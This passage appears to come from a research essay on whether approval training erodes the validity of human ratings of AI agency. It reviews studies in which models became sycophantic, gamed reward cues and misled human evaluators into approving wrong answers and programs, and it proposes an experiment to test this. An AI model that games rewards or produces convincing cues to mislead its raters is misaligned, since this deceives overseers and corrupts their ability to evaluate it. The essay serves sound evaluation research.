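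Developers usually set a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as if the developer had stopped it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty can therefore protect a cue's validity by keeping training short, but their result gives no reason to expect it to steer training away from empty cues.

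### Cheap talk and long tasks

Evidence from outside AI supports the cost argument. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects cases from economics, ecology and neuroscience in which people or natural processes reward a proxy. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the reward.

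John and colleagues divide actions into those that advance only the goal, those that raise only the proxy, and those that do both. Officials reward the proxy in the hope of encouraging actions that do both, like killing a rat and handing in its tail. But actions that raise only the proxy earn the same reward and often seem to take less effort. An optimizer that tries enough variations will eventually find one of these easier actions, even if nobody intends it to. John and colleagues expect more such shortcuts in more complex systems, but describe this as a hypothesis that needs rigorous testing.

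Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply a similar idea to language models. They argue that when developers reduce a complex aim to one score, the score still captures features such as length and deference, and training amplifies these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. The paper offers a framework for organizing published results and does not measure how hard each feature is to produce.

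For agency, the premise holds better for statements of desire and written plans than for working around an obstacle. An assistant has to do most of what the rater wants to know about in order to recover from a lost password and deliver a complete copy. Such a recovery is close to what biologists call an *index signal*, which is tied so directly to the underlying quality that an animal can't fake it. Training for that cue would have to produce at least some agency, though perhaps only in dealing with lost passwords.

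Training on long tasks could weaken the premise even for talk. Suppose a developer rewards assistants only when a program confirms that every record has arrived. Assistants that persist through interruptions then get more reward, so goal-directedness may rise while approval training adds the talk. If the share of goal-directed systems is 60% instead of 20%, and the cue still appears in 95% of those systems and 76% of the others, an assistant that shows the cue has a 65% chance of being goal-directed, close to the 67% that raters learned to expect.

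The ratings would then be right on average but would still be of little use for judging any particular assistant. A system picked at random has a 60% chance of being goal-directed, and seeing the sentence raises that chance by only 5 percentage points. Long-task training can correct the overrating without restoring the cue's validity. Training would restore validity only if it made the cue more common among goal-directed systems than among others, for example by penalizing assistants that promise to finish a task but stop early.

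### Systems trained to say less

Users may meet only trained systems, none of which were trained to show more cues. Some developers may find that customers dislike a program that claims to want things, and train it to stop. Suppose this training removes the claim from nine in ten of the assistants that made it, so that it appears in 8% of goal-directed systems and 1% of the others.

The likelihood ratio of the cue is still 8, so the few assistants that show it are as likely to be goal-directed as before. But the absence of the cue is now weaker evidence that an assistant isn't goal-directed. Of the assistants that don't show it, 19% are goal-directed, compared with 5% before training. A rater who relied on the old pattern would underestimate how likely these assistants are to be goal-directed.

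If training adds the sentence almost everywhere, its presence becomes uninformative. Removing it almost everywhere does the same to its absence. A user who knows how a developer trained its assistants could allow for this. But if a user meets equal numbers of assistants trained each way and can't tell which is which, 25% of those with the sentence will be goal-directed, compared with 16% of those without it. The cue is therefore still a poor guide, although the objection refutes the claim that users will overrate every system they meet.

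### Raters who learn

People can notice that a sign has become common. Suppose a user gives a job to ten assistants that say they want to finish, interrupts each one and checks the result. If the old completion rate of 67% still held, the chance that three or fewer would finish would be only 2%. At the new rate of 24%, it is 80%. Ten checked jobs would often be enough to make an attentive user doubt what the assistants say. But users can learn this way only if they see the results, and they may not when a task is long and nobody inspects it.

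A rater who has learned the new frequencies perfectly will assign a probability of 24% instead of 67% and stop overrating. Even this recovers only part of the loss, because a cue with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 carries very little information.

Economists have studied this problem for signals that senders can manipulate. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) suppose that senders differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can do more than that. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. For an assistant, the natural action could be how much it would talk about its aim without being rewarded for it, and gaming ability could be how readily its developer's training increases such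 talk.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a linear model of this kind:

observed talk = natural talk + *m* × β × gaming ability

Here β is the weight that raters give to talk, and *m* is how easy talk is to manipulate. Suppose natural talk matches goal-directedness exactly, gaming ability is unrelated to goal-directedness, natural talk and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and *m* = 1. Raters who learned from untrained systems start with a weight of 1. Once developers respond, half the variation in talk comes from gaming, so the best weight falls to 0.5. At that weight developers add less talk, so the best weight rises to 0.8. Developers then add more talk, and it falls to 0.61. The weight eventually settles at 0.68.

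| Weight on talk | Variation in goal-directedness that talk explains | Average squared error of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raters who don't learn) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (raters who keep re-estimating) | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (lowest error) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0 (raters who ignore talk) | 100% | 1.00 |

The errors exclude overrating that is the same for all systems. Learning helps a great deal, since raters who don't learn do no better than raters who ignore talk. But a third of the information is lost by the time the weight on talk settles. If talk were twice as easy to manipulate, the weight would settle at 0.5 and half the information would be lost. When natural talk and gaming ability are normally distributed, this loss is a constant discount at every level of talk. When raters learn, their ratings are correct on average instead of too high, but uniformly less informative.

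Raters make the smallest errors when they give talk slightly less weight than the data justify. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 barely lowers accuracy, because 0.68 is already the best fit, but it reduces the reward for gaming and so improves the data. Frankel and Kartik point out that keeping the weight lower takes commitment. Once developers game less, the best-fitting weight rises again, and raters are tempted to adopt it. A single user among millions also has no influence on how developers train. A developer that employs its own raters could commit by fixing the weight in the scoring rule. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ball gives this role to an intermediary that combines several features into one score and shows the decision-maker only that score.

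In this model, the cue loses information because gaming ability differs between developers. If every developer's training added the same amount of talk, raters could subtract it and lose no information. John and colleagues likewise note that some proxies remain informative while they inflate. Subtraction works only for cues that can keep growing. A sentence that is either present or absent loses its value even when training affects all systems equally, as in the Bayesian example.

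Gaming can also be informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. Higher stakes widened the score gap between richer and poorer students, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students did in college.

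Talk of goals could become more informative in the same way if the developers who train hardest for it also train hardest on long tasks. The linear model excludes this possibility because, in that model, gaming contributes nothing to the target. A tester could compare developers to see whether the assistants whose talk of goals increased most during training also improved most at finishing interrupted jobs.

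## Evidence on agency ratings of trained AI systems

Testing whether training has already made agency ratings less valid requires three measurements on the same systems: how often an agency cue appears, how people rate the systems that show it, and what those systems do when conditions change. Each study below covers one or two of these, often for a related quality such as warmth, human-likeness or correctness.

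### What training does to the cues

Approval training can strengthen or weaken a cue. The best-studied case is sycophancy, where a model agrees with its user despite contrary evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, cites a result by Shapira and Benade that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons people make. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets the problem up in the usual idealized form, with a KL penalty. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard kind of approval training.)

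In that form, the effect of training on a simple cue can be calculated. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's replies contain "I want to get this finished for you", and that the sentence adds 0.5 to a reply's reward but is otherwise unrelated to the reward. One unit of optimization pressure multiplies the odds of the sentence by e^0.5, raising its share to about 15%. If raters dislike the sentence and it lowers the reward by 0.5 instead, the share falls to about 6%.

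Real training runs have increased some cues a good deal. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human preferences. They used one version that wrote out its reasoning before answering and one that did not, and compared the answers before and after reinforcement learning on two sets of user requests. Closing lines that invite the user to continue, such as an offer to explain something further, became more common by 18 percentage points without reasoning and 23 with it. Self-praise, such as calling the answer comprehensive, rose by 11 and 22 points, respectively.

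Self-praise, such as describing a reply as thorough, resembles an agency cue because it is a claim of effort. The same models got worse at following simple instructions, a kind of effort that a program can check. Their score on IFEval, which tests instructions such as not using commas, fell from 50.5 to 36.8 without reasoning and from 56.0 to 36.4 with it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model's difficulty in judging whether an answer follows such instructions.

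This pattern fits the account in which training produces the cue directly. Claims of thoroughness are easy to produce, and the reward model could not detect the missing commas. But the evidence is indirect. Scores on a harder test of instructions hardly changed, and AI judges rated the trained models' answers much higher overall. The answers also grew by nearly 170 words, which left more room for remarks of any kind. Self-praise and instruction-following were measured on different requests, so we cannot tell whether the answers with the most self-praise were the careless ones.

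In a second experiment in the same paper, Bhaskar and colleagues isolated the mechanism by adding half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing "absolutely" and tracking how often the word appeared.

| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The bonus was the same at every step and for every answer, and the word is neither extreme nor unusual, yet its use went from rare to nearly universal in a few dozen steps. The slow start may come from the training method, which compares groups of eight answers to the same request. When 3% of answers contain the word, 78% of these groups have no example of it. A sudden rise can therefore have a steady cause, as with the cheating on programming tests.

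Audits of finished models give a better picture of agency cues themselves but don't show what training contributed. For *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected 376,000 questions from Reddit and had three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B) answer them. Another language model then marked each answer for nine human-like cues, including expressions of desire, agency and emotion. Two people checked 150 answers and agreed with its marks for desire and agency at least 95% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because a judge that always answered "absent" would also do well on a rare cue. Pawar and colleagues found that each model has its own framing profile, which persists across the countries and topics they examined.

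Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, found that a model can score high on one human-like cue and low on another. They used GPT-4.1 Mini to generate 690 requests for a verdict on an everyday quarrel, for instance with a partner or a coworker, and gave them to four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GPT-4.1 Mini had the most human-like style by their measure but used first-person pronouns in only 12% of its answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least human-like style and used them in 84%. A rater who judged by style would therefore rank these two models in the opposite order from a rater who judged by first-person pronouns. If a developer trained a model against one of these raters, the other's ratings might hardly change.

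### How ratings respond to a stronger cue

Extremal Goodhart can invalidate a rating only if raters keep rewarding a cue beyond its familiar range. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, and adding more or less of it strengthens or weakens a trait without new instructions or further training. Theirs made Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 is the normal model, and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to 0.28.

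In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of the trait rose linearly with vector strength. The ratings were averages of six scales, including cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. The coherence of the answers showed no clear trend.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five strengths. They talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version with those who had a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100.

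| Rating | Difference | Response to a stronger vector |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Highest at 0.5, lower at 1 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Highest at moderate strength |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No clear difference |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Highest at 0.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | Rises overall, but not in a straight line |
| AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 | Straight line |

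Liking and attribution therefore respond differently to warmth. Training for these users' approval would favour a moderately warm assistant over a colder or warmer one. Training for the human-likeness rating itself would meet no such limit within the range that Kirk and colleagues tested. This counts against the idea that ordinary approval training must produce an exaggerated assistant, but such training could still spread the cue widely at ordinary strength.

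Participants attributed more consciousness to AI assistants although the vector changed the model's measured abilities little. Across the five strengths, scores on most of 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following stayed within 2–5% of the normal model's. This favours direct production, since the researchers added the signs and the attributions followed. Other explanations remain possible, because the examples used to fit the vector included questions about the model's goals and motivations as well as its style, so the vector may have changed more than how the model talks. It also made the model much more sycophantic, and users may have responded to the flattery. In addition, the consciousness questions were about AI assistants in general, and seeming conscious is not the same as seeming to have goals.

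The trial also provides evidence on whether raters learn over time. Relationship-seeking versions of the model scored 11 points higher on engagement than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Participants' views of the model as friend or tool, however, settled within a week and did not fade. Belief that AI is really conscious was higher after a month of talking with a relationship-seeking model, but not after a single session. Relationship-seeking became less engaging, but nothing indicates that participants stopped drawing conclusions from it, and they had no reason to stop because no one showed them a test that the model failed.

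Averages like these can hide opposite responses. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), people answered hard questions about short videos with suggestions from an assistant that wrote either in standard American English or in the participants' own way of speaking. The 487 speakers of queer slang felt more social presence from the assistant that used their slang. The 498 speakers of African American English felt no more social presence from the assistant that used their dialect, and they trusted it less. Ferrario and colleagues likewise cite studies in which human-like cues made users uneasy or angrier, or frustrated experienced users. Training with a reward model fitted to one group's ratings could therefore strengthen a cue that another group interprets differently.

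### Models that people judge more human than humans

AI systems can be rated as more human-like than real people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator message a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They analysed 1,023 of these games, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

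| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 was tested with and without it, using the same weights and changing only the instructions. Without the persona, interrogators picked the real person 64% of the time, so their judgement was informative. With it, they picked the real person 27% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the human more often. All the models are old now, but this comparison doesn't depend on their age.

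In two earlier tests, interrogators judged humans to be human more often than GPT-4. These tests used a simpler format, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for humans. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% and 67%. Because the format changed, these two results and the later one can't be joined into a curve.

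GPT-4.5 could have won 73% of the time without being a supernormal stimulus, meaning one that shows human traits more strongly than any human does. Suppose each partner makes an impression of humanness, these impressions are normally distributed with the same spread for people and for the model, and the interrogator picks whoever makes the stronger impression. A 73% win rate then puts the model's average 0.87 standard deviations above the average person's, at about the 81st percentile of people.

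Selection helps explain the model's result. The researchers had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that performed best. The human partners were whoever signed up, including people who were dull, distracted or odd. Comparing the best of many candidates with a random person favours the candidate, even if neither does anything extreme.

Some cues still worked, but interrogators mostly relied on small talk (61% of games) and social and emotional questions (half of games). They most often cited linguistic style and the flow of the conversation as their reasons. One was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because it "had human vibes". Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre to see how their partner would react, or used tricks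 such as telling it to ignore its instructions. Verdicts were also more accurate when they were based on the partner not knowing something that any AI should know. Validity therefore failed cue by cue, starting with the easy and popular cues. This fits direct production better than a constant discount or a failure confined to extreme ratings, although Jones and Bergen measured only humanness, which a system can imitate whether or not it has goals.

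### Raters who approve more wrong answers

Most overoptimization experiments use a second model in place of human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human raters and knew the correct answers, so their experiment most closely matches the distinction between *R*, *M* and *G*. In it, *R* is the reward used in training, *M* is a person's verdict on an answer, and *G* is whether the answer is correct.

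The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters, both now outdated. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on evaluations of this task and the other on general preferences between chatbots. 35 evaluators with experience in careful reading had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

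| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Change in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues based the last column only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

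With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. These rates limit how strongly approval can indicate that an answer is correct. Even if evaluators had approved every correct answer, they would have approved correct answers only 2.4 times as often as wrong ones before training and 1.5 times as often afterwards. If half the answers are correct, an approved answer has at most a 71% chance of being correct before training and 61% afterwards.

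The trained models earned approval with cues that normally accompany good work. The model that answered questions about passages selected or invented supporting evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and its wrong programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Because these cues were not exaggerated, a rater who distrusted only unusually emphatic answers would have caught little of this, which again favours direct production.

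The study measured evaluators' verdicts only before and after the model's training, so it can't show at which level of approval they fail. But evaluators gave their confidence in steps of 25%, and after training they more often accepted wrong answers with high confidence, so the verdicts got worse even at the top of the scale. In the programming task, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, chosen because evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. Training on such a weak standard was likely to cause some loss of validity, which limits what the result shows. The result for the passages partly reflects the evaluators' time limits, since the people who set the correct answers had none.

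The same study gives a rare estimate of how much rater error is shared. In the programming task, two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but a verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. In a simple linear model, the truth accounts for 24% (0.49²) of the variation in verdicts, shared mistakes account for 39% (the 63% that raters have in common minus that 24%), and individual noise accounts for the remaining 37%. Averaging the verdicts of more such evaluators would raise the correlation with the truth from 0.49 to at most 0.62.

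Regressional Goodhart depends on noise in individual ratings, which is plentiful in other data too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. The paper suggests that people have no real preference about routine content such as greetings, and that the order of the answers and differences in how people use the scale add more noise. Some discount at every level is therefore nearly certain. But noise alone can't explain why evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, because Wen and colleagues used the same kind of evaluators and the same questions.

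### Measuring goal-directedness without raters

For agency, a behavioural test takes the place of a list of correct answers. The block-tower tasks of Everitt and colleagues are the most developed example, and they include a small test of whether a cue is valid. Models that were more inclined to rebuild a fallen tower generally also scored higher on goal-directedness, as expected if persistence is a good sign of goal-directedness, but the Gemini models were an exception. The cue's validity therefore depended on the model family, much as the validity of a reward model's scores can depend on which language model wrote the answers.

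Models' task performance was only weakly related to their goal-directedness, and several models scored as fully goal-directed on one task but fell short on others. So neither a benchmark score nor a single task can replace the full test. The method assumes that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model doesn't fully use its abilities on the short ones either, the method underestimates its skills and overestimates its goal-directedness. The method also covers only goals that the tester states in the prompt, so a model that had acquired some other aim in training could score low while pursuing that aim steadily. The maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues, where a model fetched a key it no longer needed, show one way to look for such an aim.

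None of these studies pairs a behavioural test of goal-directedness with human agency ratings at several levels of training. Everitt and colleagues ran such a test but used no human raters. Kirk and colleagues used human raters and varied a cue across five levels, but didn't include a behavioural test. Wen and colleagues used human raters and an independent standard, but they measured correctness rather than agency and compared only two stages. The available results suggest that direct production is likely for related qualities, but they can't establish it for agency and provide almost no evidence about the top 1% of ratings.

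### The missing experiment

A researcher could fill the gap by using one starting model and a job that can be interrupted, such as copying customer records. People would rate the model's agency in a large sample of transcripts, and a reward model would learn to predict their ratings. The researcher would then train the starting model against the reward model and save checkpoints at KL divergences of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.62 nats, and at two much larger values, perhaps 20 and 80.

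The three nearer checkpoints match the best of *n* drafts from the starting model, for *n* = 4, 16 and 100. Sampling these best-of-*n* drafts too would separate the effects of selecting drafts from the effects of producing them. With 300 selected drafts at each *n*, the share that finish the job would have a standard error of at most 3 percentage points, and the largest set would require generating 30,000 drafts.

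Raters would see each transcript only up to the moment before the interruption, in random order and without knowing which checkpoint it came from. With 3,000 transcripts from the starting point and from each of the five checkpoints, and two ratings per transcript, the study would need 36,000 ratings. This is feasible, since Kirk and colleagues collected 37,556 ratings for each of their daily measures.

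The test would resume the job from the saved state after changing something. In some runs, the password would no longer work. In others, the copy would already be complete, so a goal-directed assistant should check it and stop, while one stuck in a loop would carry on. The researcher would run several continuations of each transcript to measure the degree of goal-directedness instead of recording a single pass or fail. The researcher would also test the component skills at every checkpoint, as Everitt and colleagues did, because training could damage an assistant's ability to request a password without making it less goal-directed. Testing 100 transcripts in each of four bands of ratings, plus the 30 with the highest ratings, would require 2,580 in all.

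The calibration curve at each checkpoint would then show which account is right. The numbers below are invented. In this example, half of the assistants finish an interrupted job, and ratings at first predict well which ones do.

| Share that finish, by rating | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| More noise in the ratings | 35% | 50% | 65% | 73% |
| Failure at the extremes | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
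| Training produces the cue | 38% | 50% | 54% | 55% |

The last row assumes that 80% of the assistants that don't finish learn to talk exactly like those that do. A failure at the extremes would be easy to recognize. Extra noise and direct production both flatten the curve, so the researcher would need two more comparisons to tell them apart. Averaging more raters should undo much of the flattening if the cause is independent noise, but not if assistants without goals have learned to talk like the others. If direct production is the cause, best-of-*n* winners rated 8 should still have an 80% chance of finishing, while assistants rated 8 at a checkpoint with the same KL divergence would have a lower chance.

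The researcher should plot each curve twice, once against the rating and once against its rank. If training merely raised every rating by two points, only the first plot would shift. A user who remembered what an 8 used to mean would overrate the assistants, but could still use the ratings to pick the best one as well as before.

A second series of checkpoints, trained only on whether a program confirms a complete copy, would show how much goal-directedness rises when developers reward the result. Each series needs several runs, because Deng and colleagues found that cheating began at different times even in runs with identical settings. One group of raters should judge transcripts from every checkpoint and learn the test results as they go, while another group judges them without seeing any results. If only the first group's curve recovers, the ratings had failed because people were still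 using what they had learned from older systems. If neither recovers, the transcripts no longer contain the information raters need, and more experience would not help those who see only what the assistant wrote.

An easier first step would be to steer a model instead of training one. Researchers could apply a vector for talk about goals at five strengths, as Kirk and colleagues did for relationship-seeking, and measure how far agency ratings rise with the cue. The interrupted-job test would show whether the assistant's behaviour changes too. The experiment would show whether ratings keep rising when the talk about goals is stronger than in ordinary conversation, the part of the extremal account that existing studies leave most open. It would not show what approval training does, because researchers would choose the strength.
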